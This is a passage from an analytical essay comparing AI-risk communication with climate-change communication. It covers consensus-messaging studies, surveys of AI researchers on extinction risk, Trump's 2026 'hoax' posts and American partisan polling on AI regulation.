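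Kahan (2017), in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, disputed the original paper's conclusion. The paper's averages had mostly combined people who saw the message with people who did not, so he separated the two groups. Their final answers differed clearly only on perceived agreement. Support for action was 2.5 points higher in the message group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The control group, which had read a story about a *Star Wars* cartoon, became more convinced that climate change is happening by just as much as the message group did. Kahan also argued that the later links in the model were only correlations, because the statistical analysis traced the message's effect no further than the first step.

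The original team replied that an effect weakens at each step of a causal chain, so a study can miss a real effect on the final outcome. Kahan had mainly compared people's final answers. When the team compared how much each person's answers had changed, they found that the message increased worry about climate change and belief that humans are causing it. They added that a larger replication found clear effects on every outcome. Kahan was right that readers needed to see the two groups separately, but the message probably did have a small effect.

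A much bigger experiment supports both judgements. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Geiger and colleagues (2024) divided 10,527 people into three groups. One read the 97 per cent message, one read the same message with an addition, and one was a control. The table compares the effect of the plain message with the gaps Kahan found in the 2015 data.

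| Outcome | Gap between groups in the 2015 data (points out of 100) | Effect in 27 countries (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 12.8 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 1.3 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 2.6 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 2.5 | 0.02 |

The message mainly corrects people's estimates of how many scientists agree. The international volunteers were mostly city dwellers with degrees, who already put scientific agreement at about 85 per cent on average, so other audiences might have more to learn. The message did not backfire among people on the political right or people who distrust climate scientists. They corrected their estimates slightly more than others did, mainly because their initial estimates were less accurate. The message also costs very little, and a tiny effect on millions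 of people may be worth having.

The addition to the message matters more for AI. It told readers that 88 per cent of scientists, according to a survey of IPCC authors, consider climate change a crisis. This did not further increase worry, support or the belief that there is a crisis. Geiger and colleagues suggest that readers may already have roughly known the figure, or that 88 per cent may be too low to convince, since even a little visible dissent can weaken such a message. They did not test either explanation. If the second is right, a figure near 50 per cent is unlikely to persuade readers.

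It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Kahan cites an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov in which a consensus message made Americans more confident that humans cause climate change, but the gain had disappeared six months later. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Branch, 2026) found that in April 2026, 58 per cent of Americans said most scientists think global warming is happening, while 20 per cent still thought scientists disagreed a lot. Opponents of climate policy were spreading doubt during the same years as the consensus campaigns, so the poll cannot show what the campaigns achieved. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a campaigner, blames the approach itself because, in the writer's experience, the percentage never touched people's daily lives, whereas a summer that cut days from a child's school year did.

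### A statement without a percentage

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement for AI researchers and other prominent people to sign. Those who signed declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) lists Yoshua Bengio among the signatories.

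A list of signatures shows that some eminent people hold a view, but not what share of their field agrees. The statement also doesn't commit signatories to a probability of extinction, so a researcher who puts it at 1 per cent can sign alongside one who puts it at 50 per cent. This makes signatures easier to gather, but it also means the statement is not evidence that the signatories expect a catastrophe.

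Climate change is missing from the examples, although it is probably the global risk that most readers think of first. The words "such as" leave room for it, so signing did not imply that warming is less serious. But a nuclear war or a pandemic can kill enormous numbers of people within months, and a reader who groups AI with them will not picture a slow rise over a century. The omission also let the signatories avoid an argument with environmentalists about which danger is worse.

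Bengio himself has said that climate change left decades to respond, whereas AI may not. He is only one signatory, and the drafters may have had other reasons. If they wanted to avoid party politics, pandemics were an odd choice three years after Covid arrived.

### What surveys of AI researchers measure

A survey can estimate what share of experts hold a view. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research organization where Katja Grace has led four rounds since 2016. AI Impacts ran the latest in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

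In the widely quoted question, respondents estimated the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question combined, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. Since the question covers both extinction and a lasting loss of power, the answers do not show how many respondents expect anyone to die.

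*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records that a year earlier the median had been 5 per cent and the mean 16.2. The mean then rose by about two points, while the median doubled to 10 per cent. People asked for a probability tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a few respondents change their answers. It could easily fall back, since only 51 per cent of respondents gave a figure of 10 or above. A headline saying that researchers' estimate of doom had doubled in a year would therefore be a poor summary of the change.

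Small changes in wording can greatly change survey answers. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and the researchers are not sure why the answers are 56 years apart. There is no reason to think that answers to the extinction question are less affected by wording.

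Nine in ten of the researchers invited to take the survey did not answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper on the 2023 round, reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes a gross distortion less likely. But worried people may still answer more often than unworried colleagues of the same age and rank. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that such surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Developers of the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented too, because they now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. She may well be right, but good methods cannot fully make up for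 such a low response rate.

Estimates of AI risk vary widely depending on which experts are asked and what they are asked. A panel of 272 specialists convened by MIT researchers judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. In that study, losses of more than 100 billion US dollars were enough to count as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina's losses exceeded that amount. In an earlier forecasting tournament, the estimated chance of human extinction from AI this century was near 3 per cent.

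AI researchers may also not be experts on this question. Climate scientists study the subject they are asked about, whereas someone who publishes on image recognition knows a great deal about neural networks but may never have thought hard about how societies lose control of a technology. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's founders, recently called a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but he said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it.

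### The strongest sentence the data support

A careful speaker could say this:

In a December 2024 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, about half of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

IDM notes that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. The survey question sets no such deadline, but extinction is a far worse outcome than most of those frameworks cover.

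The AI sentence also makes a different kind of claim from the climate one. "Human-caused climate change is happening" is a finding about the present, which scientists can check against measurements, whereas the AI sentence reports guesses about the future. It also contains two percentages, and a listener who confuses them may conclude that half of AI researchers expect extinction, or that a tenth do. The minorities differ too. The few climate papers outside the 97 per cent reject human-caused warming or call its cause uncertain, but a researcher outside the AI majority may have put the chance of human extinction at 5 per cent, which does not dismiss the risk. The AI sentence therefore makes the field look more divided about whether to worry than it is, while the climate format would make it look more united about what will happen than it is.

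Expert agreement on AI risk also lacks a second line of evidence like the count of papers that Cook and colleagues used to confirm the climate consensus. Few AI papers set out to establish whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so a similar count would mostly find abstracts that take no position. In this field, the lack of a position would not mean that researchers took the answer for granted.

A speaker might do better to cite what researchers want than what they predict. Pillay (2024), writing in *Time* about the 2023 survey, reported that views varied widely but that the researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". "All" can't be literally true of more than 2,700 people, and the retelling has turned a broad majority into a consensus. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which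 more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A majority for slowing down is easier to grasp than a median probability. But it is a view about policy, and the public may reasonably feel that researchers have no special authority on policy.

### How an audience might take it

Neither van der Linden's team nor Geiger's tested a message about AI. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* provides some evidence from outside climate, since it extended the research to the safety of genetically modified food, but that message also tells people that scientists have settled a question. A message about AI would have to persuade people that scientists have not settled the question and that this is alarming.

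The gateway effect also works only on people who underestimate the experts' agreement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* polled the audience at a Harvard discussion of AI risk, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before anyone spoke, the audience's average estimate of the risk was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' average in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, and the event did not test a consensus message. Still, the researchers' figures would have given these people reason to worry less.

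Opponents could also rebut a claim of expert consensus more easily on AI than on climate. Climate campaigners have faced organizations that manufactured doubt about a real consensus, while anyone contesting a consensus on AI can cite a respected scientist who disagrees. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, found them divided on the risks and on whether AI systems that improve their successors could set off runaway progress.

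Their disagreement has a pattern, however, that a speaker could describe. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down arguments about AI from a long-running interview podcast. On existential risk they found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. The two sides differed on what will happen and what causes what, but rarely on current facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what today's systems can do, but they disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a random sample of the field. Even so, telling the public that "experts agree on the facts and disagree about how much time we have to fix mistakes" would be more informative than quoting a median.

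### A consensus process at NeurIPS

If no consensus exists, researchers could try to build one. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that the field's leading conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, should lead this work. He thinks the International AI Safety Report summarizes the evidence well, but he distinguishes summarizing from getting scientists to argue until they find what they can jointly endorse. He takes the IPCC as his model because its authors reach agreement through discussion, without a vote, and use fixed terms for likelihood where they remain uncertain.

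He proposes that NeurIPS start small by setting up a working group that meets throughout the year, trying a special track for papers that review or reconcile conflicting evidence, and holding debates with surveys of the participants' views before and after. His sample topics are technical, such as which tests of AI models policymakers can trust, and whether the computing power used to train a model is a sensible way to decide which models a law should cover.

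Some researchers will object that a scientific conference should stay out of politics, or that the field is too divided. Bommasani answers that NeurIPS already publishes work on policy, and that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before the IPCC's long effort. The second answer is only partly convincing, since climate scientists had decades and a growing body of measurements to help them reach agreement. Another difficulty is that companies help fund NeurIPS. Bommasani thinks the conference could adapt its existing conflict-of-interest rules, which seems optimistic when the question is how to regulate the sponsors.

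Agreement on which tests to trust would be valuable, and would resemble the climate consensus more closely than any survey of fears does. But it would not let campaigners say that experts agree about catastrophe. Bommasani concedes that the search for consensus has led the IPCC to favour expected outcomes, for which scientists can agree on numbers, and sometimes to play down extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about the extreme outcomes.

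## How climate became a party issue, and whether AI policy is following

American politicians divided over climate change during the same decades in which scientists came to agree about it, so scientific doubt is a poor explanation for the divide. Anyone who hopes to keep AI out of party politics needs a better one. The risk that comparing AI to climate change will make AI a party issue depends on what caused the climate divide and whether the comparison could reproduce those causes.

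### How the parties came apart

In his 1988 campaign for president, the Republican George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1992 he signed the UN's climate convention, and the Senate approved it with little opposition. The parties still agreed five years later, when senators voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries from cuts or seriously harmed the American economy.

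The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway, and George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. In 2003 James Inhofe, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the Senate's environment committee, suggested that man-made warming might be the "greatest hoax ever perpetrated on the American people". Many Republicans did not share this view. John McCain, the party's candidate for president in 2008, wanted a legal limit on emissions. The same year Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, appeared with the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, in an advertisement calling for action.

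In 2009, eight House Republicans voted for a bill to cap emissions. Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican who had proposed a carbon tax instead, lost his primary the next year. Newt Gingrich, who had appeared with Nancy Pelosi in a 2008 advertisement calling for action on climate change, later called the ad the dumbest thing he had done in years. In 2022, no Republican in either chamber voted for the Inflation Reduction Act.

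### Why it happened

Few voters read climate research, so most rely on people they trust. An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure that supporters use to form their own position. In *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, Guber (2013) saw such cues as a major reason Republican and Democratic voters moved apart on climate. Cues can explain why voters followed their leaders, but not why Republican leaders changed direction.

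Organized opposition helped make climate a party issue. Fossil-fuel companies paid for campaigns and think tanks that questioned the science, and Americans for Prosperity, a group backed by the Koch family's oil and manufacturing fortune, persuaded hundreds of politicians to sign a pledge against climate taxes. After Inglis lost, a Republican who supported such a tax could easily imagine losing too.

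Many Republicans also disliked the remedies. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) had Republicans and Democrats read a forecast of rising temperatures and a proposed remedy. Republicans accepted the forecast more readily when the remedy was free-market innovation than when it was government regulation, while the remedy made little difference to Democrats. The habit is not limited to the right, since supporters of gun control played down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. These experiments show that disliking a remedy can make a person doubt the problem, but they cannot show how much of a party's change came about this way.

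Identity may have kept the division in place once it existed, because people who change sides on their party's signature issue risk losing friends and standing. But identity is hard to separate from sincere political belief. In *AIPolitics 19*, Saunders recalls that he and Alan Abramowitz, a fellow political scientist, analysed American election surveys from 1952 to 2004 and found that party loyalty followed ideology more closely than social background. He now thinks party loyalty and ideology move together so closely that often nobody can tell which is influencing the other.

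The causes probably reinforced one another, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. But they lead to different advice about AI. If cues matter most, then it is very important which politicians speak first. If the main cause is dislike of the remedies, advocates should worry less about the comparisons they draw and more about the policies they propose.

### Less partisan elsewhere

Climate change does not have to divide political parties. In 1989 Margaret Thatcher, Britain's Conservative prime minister, urged the UN to negotiate a climate convention. Nearly every member of the British parliament supported the Climate Change Act of 2008, and a Conservative government strengthened its target in 2019. Australia has been closer to the American pattern. The conservative government that took office in 2013 repealed the country's carbon price within a year. Agreement can also break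 down after many years. In October 2025 the British Conservatives promised to repeal the 2008 Act.

An advocate in Berlin or Copenhagen therefore risks less by using the climate comparison than one in Washington. However, most leading AI companies are American, and any federal law binding them has to pass through American party politics.

### What state legislators thought about AI

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied American state politics in the last years before ChatGPT. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators about AI policy, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2 per cent. Of the respondents, 65 per cent wanted to start regulating AI straight away, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans said AI's social and ethical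 risks were a major concern rather than not too hard to deal with.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about particular uses of AI. Some 51 per cent of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 per cent of Republicans. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65 and 29 per cent.

Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part, so the parties could have differed by 15 points on a question without the survey reliably detecting it. People who answer an email about AI policy may also be unusually interested in AI. The survey is decent evidence that the parties had not yet taken opposite sides, but weak evidence that they agreed.

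The researchers also studied the votes, hearings and floor debates behind AI regulations that three states enacted between 2019 and 2022.

| Law | What it required | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the workings of software that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Employers must tell job applicants, and get their consent, before AI reviews their video interviews | Both parties in favour |
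| Illinois, 2021 amendment | Some employers that use AI to select interviewees must report applicants' race and ethnicity | A small group of Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers must test their pricing systems for discrimination and report the results | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition systems for police and public schools | Democrats and some Republicans in favour |

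Because all of these measures became law, the researchers could not observe bills that party conflict had killed. They interpret the survey and the laws using four possible "partisan triggers" drawn from earlier research on policymaking. These are choices that can divide legislators on a new subject: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the subject falls into. Jacobson and colleagues do not discuss the climate analogy, but they list environmental regulation among the areas where the parties may already have competing positions. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether the analogy would set off any of the triggers.

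### Would the comparison set off the triggers?

The comparison looks most dangerous where it affects how the problem is defined. Supporters of the Idaho bill first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents replied that no such bias existed, or that the existing bail system was worse. The sponsor, a Republican, then argued instead that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. Legislators removed the requirement to show that the software was free from bias, and the bill passed unanimously. In Colorado in 2021, racial discrimination remained central to the debate, and the vote split by party.

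Jacobson and colleagues conclude that the parties cooperate more easily when a technology seems to create a new problem than when it seems to worsen an old, polarized one. Comparing AI to climate change loses that advantage because it gives legislators a party position to rely on, which they would not have if they heard instead that engineers cannot explain how their own systems work.

The policy tools people associate with climate change are a milder risk. In the survey, 67 per cent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation of AI, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Most other Republicans wanted lighter oversight, and 8 per cent would have left the industry to regulate itself. The best-known climate policies are taxes, limits on emissions and treaties, so a Republican who hears AI compared to climate change may expect similar policies for AI, even though the comparison does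 not commit anyone to a particular tool. If Campbell and Kay are right, that Republican may then start to doubt the danger too.

A speaker can reduce this risk by naming a modest remedy, such as the Illinois rule on telling applicants about AI. But Jacobson and colleagues suspect that agreement on such rules is partly a "pseudo-consensus", since Democrats may accept a weak rule as a first step while Republicans may accept it to prevent a stronger one. Two years after the parties agreed in Illinois, some Republicans there opposed a duty that only required reporting. Modest remedies also do little for someone who thinks AI might kill everybody.

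The people who take part in a debate can also divide legislators. When legislators were asked whom they should listen to on AI, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, and Democrats ranked intergovernmental bodies, such as the UN, higher than Republicans did. For that reason, "IPCC for AI" is an unfortunate phrase to use with Republican legislators, whatever they think about the climate. The two parties ranked academics about the same on specific questions about ethics or security, and all six academics who took part in Colorado's hearings on facial recognition supported the restrictions, which split the Republicans.

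The business witnesses complicate the comparison with climate. In Idaho, a trade association for bail insurers helped draft the bill because software that got more defendants released before trial threatened its members' income. Coal and oil companies had the most to lose from climate policy, so they had strong reason to oppose regulation. Some of the businesses that AI threatens may want regulation, and Republicans tend to listen to businesses. An advocate who expects a repeat of the climate fight could overlook these potential allies.

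These cases suggest that a bill's policy area depends on what it regulates and who testifies, and that comparing AI to climate change does little by itself to move AI into an area that belongs to one party. Jacobson and colleagues, who call the search for a friendlier policy area "subsystem shopping", think Colorado's facial recognition bill gained Republican votes partly because it covered schools as well as the police. Mentioning the climate in a speech does not send an AI bill to the environment committee, though it may affect how legislators and reporters think of AI, which is a real but smaller drawback. A bill about data centre emissions would belong to environmental policy even without the analogy.

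### Trump's "hoax" posts

Donald Trump, an opponent of AI regulation, was the most prominent person to link climate change and AI in 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Two days later, Trump published six posts on his social network, Truth Social, according to an AFP report in RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026).

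In one of them he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to the Russia investigation, Ukraine and his two impeachments, but did not mention the climate (Stan, 2026, *'I am the Hoax Buster,' Trump says of AI safety fears*). In another he called the fear of an AI takeover wilder than the "Global Warming Scam". He linked the two subjects most closely in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*. He claimed that those who warn about AI, or object to data centres, "are the same people" who said climate change would end the world, a warning he also called a "HOAX". In a follow-up post about his list of supposed hoaxes, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Trump’s AI Message*, he blamed the Democrats, calling them "Radical Left Dumocrats".

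He repeated the comparison on 21 September in a post that Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026) reprints with approval. He wrote that people had predicted everyone would be dead in twelve years because of global warming, and that "nobody was dead". Truthout's *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears* responds by citing an estimate from the Lancet Countdown, a yearly review of climate and health, that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year over the past decade. Some of those people would have died without global warming, but clearly not all. His claim about "the same people" is also weak, because the warnings that provoked his first posts came from the heads of AI companies, who are not prominent in the climate movement.

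The posts were nonetheless a clear elite cue. Trump told his supporters which party to blame for the new fear and which old argument it resembled. Stan reports that Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him. Conservative broadcasters took up the comparison the same day, according to The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'*. Sean Hannity accused Barack Obama of urging Democrats to frighten people about AI as they had about global warming, and Ben Shapiro said the AI fears reminded him of predictions about ice caps and drowning polar bears.

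### Did the analogy cause any of this?

There is little evidence that AI safety advocates brought this on themselves by comparing AI to climate change, though they had done so for years. Nobody has identified an advocate's comparison that Trump was responding to. He and the broadcasters also had other comparisons to use, even if no advocate had ever mentioned the climate. Trump likened AI warnings to other things he calls hoaxes, the broadcasters mentioned Covid just as readily, and Will Cain of Fox said fear had set nuclear power back by half a century.

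Trump had other reasons to oppose restraint. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, lists the race with China, the boom in construction and share prices, and the attention of technology executives. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* adds that Trump has spent millions of dollars on technology shares. Basu also writes that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had already blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials. That accusation presents AI safety as a Democratic cause without relying on the comparison to climate change.

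The parties were also divided over AI before the posts, for reasons that would divide them whatever AI was compared to. Colorado's insurance law split the parties in 2021 over race and regulation. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Jacobson and colleagues saw fewer chances for cooperation after 2022, as companies coordinated their lobbying more and legislators moved from general principles to stricter rules.

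Trump's posts express dislike of the remedy. In one, he asked why the leaders of any industry would want regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and also denied that there was anything to regulate. This is the pattern Campbell and Kay found, although a president's public statements are poor evidence of what he privately believes.

So the analogy probably did little to cause the polarization, but it has become riskier to use. Before September 2026, an American advocate who compared AI to climate change risked reminding some conservatives of a cause they disliked. Now the comparison also seems to confirm the president's claim that the same people are behind both causes. The posts alone don't show how large this added risk is. To measure it, researchers would have to give Republicans the same AI warning with and without the comparison.

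### Restraint in both parties

Neither party has a single position on AI. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) links to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. The bill would create a federal agency to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed federal testing of the most advanced systems before release. That summer the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI laws. Even Trump wrote on 21 September that "we will be careful" and that the Justice Department was there to rein things in. Eight days later he signed a voluntary safety accord with AI companies.

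Saunders thinks the split among politicians, donors and advisers is new and cuts across the parties. Sanders and Reid Hoffman, a technology investor and Democratic donor, want the same party to win elections but disagree sharply about AI. Parts of the labour left and the populist right are now on the same side. Saunders expects AI to be absorbed into existing party divisions among voters, as trade and immigration were, but he describes the public as not yet sorted into camps the way it is on climate. He sees two developments that could change this, neither of which depends on anyone's choice of analogy. The first, an idea he takes from Andy Hall, is a rise in unemployment of about two points that people clearly blame on AI. The second is a spreading revolt over data centres, which has so far been strongest in rural, Republican places.

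Doubts about an AI catastrophe also cross party lines. An opinion piece in Salon, a left-leaning magazine, mocks Trump's "hoax" talk but also accuses "fearmongers" of stacking one hypothetical on another, and ranks climate change as the greater threat. Hattiangadi and colleagues, writing the day after the November midterm elections, also dismiss claims of an imminent AI apocalypse. An American politician's party is a good guide to whether he accepts the warning on climate, but a much worse one on AI.

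Bipartisan support for AI safety rules may not last. Climate also had a bipartisan period, when John McCain sponsored emissions bills and Newt Gingrich made a climate ad with Nancy Pelosi, and it ended within a few years. Josh Hawley's bill shows that a Republican can support strict AI safety rules in 2025, but McCain was able to support a limit on emissions in 2003. How such Republicans do in their next primaries will be a better sign of whether AI policy is becoming a party issue.

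### A sceptic's version of the comparison

In December 2026 the comparison appeared on Watts Up With That?, a popular website that disputes mainstream climate science and an unlikely source of support for AI safety advocates. The guest article *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (2026) argues that national interests largely determine how far governments depart from scientific assessments, "on climate towards alarm, on AI towards dismissal".

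Trump had used the comparison to dismiss both dangers. The guest author used it to say that governments exaggerate climate change and play down AI risk, so someone who rejects climate warnings need not reject AI warnings as well. This is mildly encouraging for an advocate with a conservative audience. But it is only one article, and its readers came to the site to read about the failings of climate policy. An advocate who borrowed the argument would also have to tell environmentalists that governments exaggerate climate change, which would lose that audience.

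The argument also does not fit the United States well. Its president has spent the autumn calling both dangers a hoax, so his government has shown no alarm about climate change. National interest may still explain a good deal, because a country that produces large amounts of oil and leads the world in AI stands to lose money by taking either warning seriously.

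## Party, climate concern and AI concern in surveys

Ordinary Democrats and Republicans disagree much less about AI than about global warming, though how much less depends on the question. In surveys since late 2025, the partisan gap in answers about the dangers of AI and the need to control it has ranged from about 2 to 25 percentage points. The gap on climate policy is close to 60 points.

### Concern about AI in daily life

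Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table gives the share who were more concerned than excited, using data from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Pew counts independents with the party they lean towards.

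| Year | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 | Republicans +14 |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | Republicans +14 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | Republicans +13 |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | Republicans +9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | Democrats +1 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | Democrats +7 |

The tie in the 2025 row comes from a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). A year later, the tie looks more like two trends crossing than the rare consensus some reporters saw, as in Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. Democrats had been growing more worried since 2021 and Republicans less worried since 2023. Both trends were continuing in June 2026, though the Republican decline had nearly stopped.

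Most of the change since 2023 came from liberal Democrats, among whom concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent, and conservative Republicans, among whom it fell by 14 points. Concern among moderates in both parties barely changed. Democrats have also become more likely than Republicans to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 58 per cent of Democrats thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026, 68 per cent of Republicans and 75 per cent of Democrats thought so.

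This is roughly what one would expect if committed partisans were taking cues from their leaders, although Pew did not test that. Trump's "hoax" posts cannot be the cause, because he wrote them three months after the June 2026 survey. The early years of the series also do not fit well with the view that AI simply inherited its politics from climate change, since in 2021 Republicans were less worried than Democrats about warming but more worried about AI.

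### Danger, rules, companies and presidents

Other surveys seem to contradict Pew, or each other, mostly because they ask about different things. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison call AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue". In their online survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, 48.7 per cent of Democrats and 47.0 per cent of Republicans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society. Similarly, 27 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans thought it would greatly benefit society. The results were published in June 2026, but the survey took place only four months after Pew found the parties tied, so the two findings agree quite well.

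*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, covers interviews with 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, most of them the same people. In the summer, 41 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative, a difference that chance alone could produce in groups of this size. Chance can't explain the larger gap on regulation, where 80 per cent of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 58 per cent of Republicans. In the spring, those figures were 77 and 53 per cent.

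Republicans and Democrats are close on whether AI will do harm but much further apart on whether government should have done more about it. Most Republicans still chose "too little", so advocates of AI rules start with a majority in both parties, which climate campaigners do not have.

Annenberg's pollsters also asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life, six in the summer and seven in the spring. In both parties, 57 per cent expected a positive effect on medicine. More Democrats than Republicans expected harm to privacy (74 against 65 per cent) and jobs (66 against 50 per cent). The gap in expected harm was widest for the environment, at 58 against 37 per cent. The environment is the only area on the list that overlaps with climate politics, so this is some evidence that mentioning it makes AI a more partisan topic. However, Democrats may simply know or care more about data centres' use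 of electricity and water.

Survey answers about trust in regulators mostly reflect who is president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares surveys from 2024, when Joe Biden was in office, and February 2026. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats. The reversal came early in Trump's term. By March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI, according to Tech Brew. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* describes a similar pattern, with Democrats and independents doubtful and Republicans divided. Many Democrats evidently want strict rules but doubt that this administration will write them,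 so their distrust does not imply that they oppose regulation.

Naming a politician in the question widens the partisan gap. In an earlier edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers only the spring interviews, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump of regulating AI. This 65-point gap is wider than the one on global warming, but it mainly shows that Democrats prefer Harris to Trump. The figures were similar for the economy, at 84 per cent of Democrats and 9 per cent of Republicans.

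Opinions of AI companies are a separate matter. In the Axios Harris reputation poll of May 2026, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024, according to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems*. These are points on a reputation score, not percentages of people, so they are not directly comparable with the other gaps. Anthropic's score differed by only 1 point between the parties. Its public quarrel with the Trump administration over surveillance and autonomous weapons may have kept Democrats friendly, and evidently did not hurt it much among Republicans. Pew found a shift in the same direction as OpenAI's for companies in general. The parties were level in 2024 on whether American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, but by February 2026 Democrats were 12 points more likely to have little or no confidence in them.

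The share of people who report a favourable or unfavourable view of AI in general depends heavily on the answers a poll offers. In an NBC News poll from late February and early March 2026, 26 per cent of voters had a favourable view and 46 per cent a negative one (The Washington Times, 2026). Seven weeks later, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* put the figures at 43 and 54 per cent. Opinion probably did not improve that fast. More than a quarter of NBC's respondents took neither side, compared with very few of Fox's. In the Fox poll, 53 per cent of Republicans were favourable, so at most 47 per cent were unfavourable, at least 14 points below the 61 per cent of Democrats who were.

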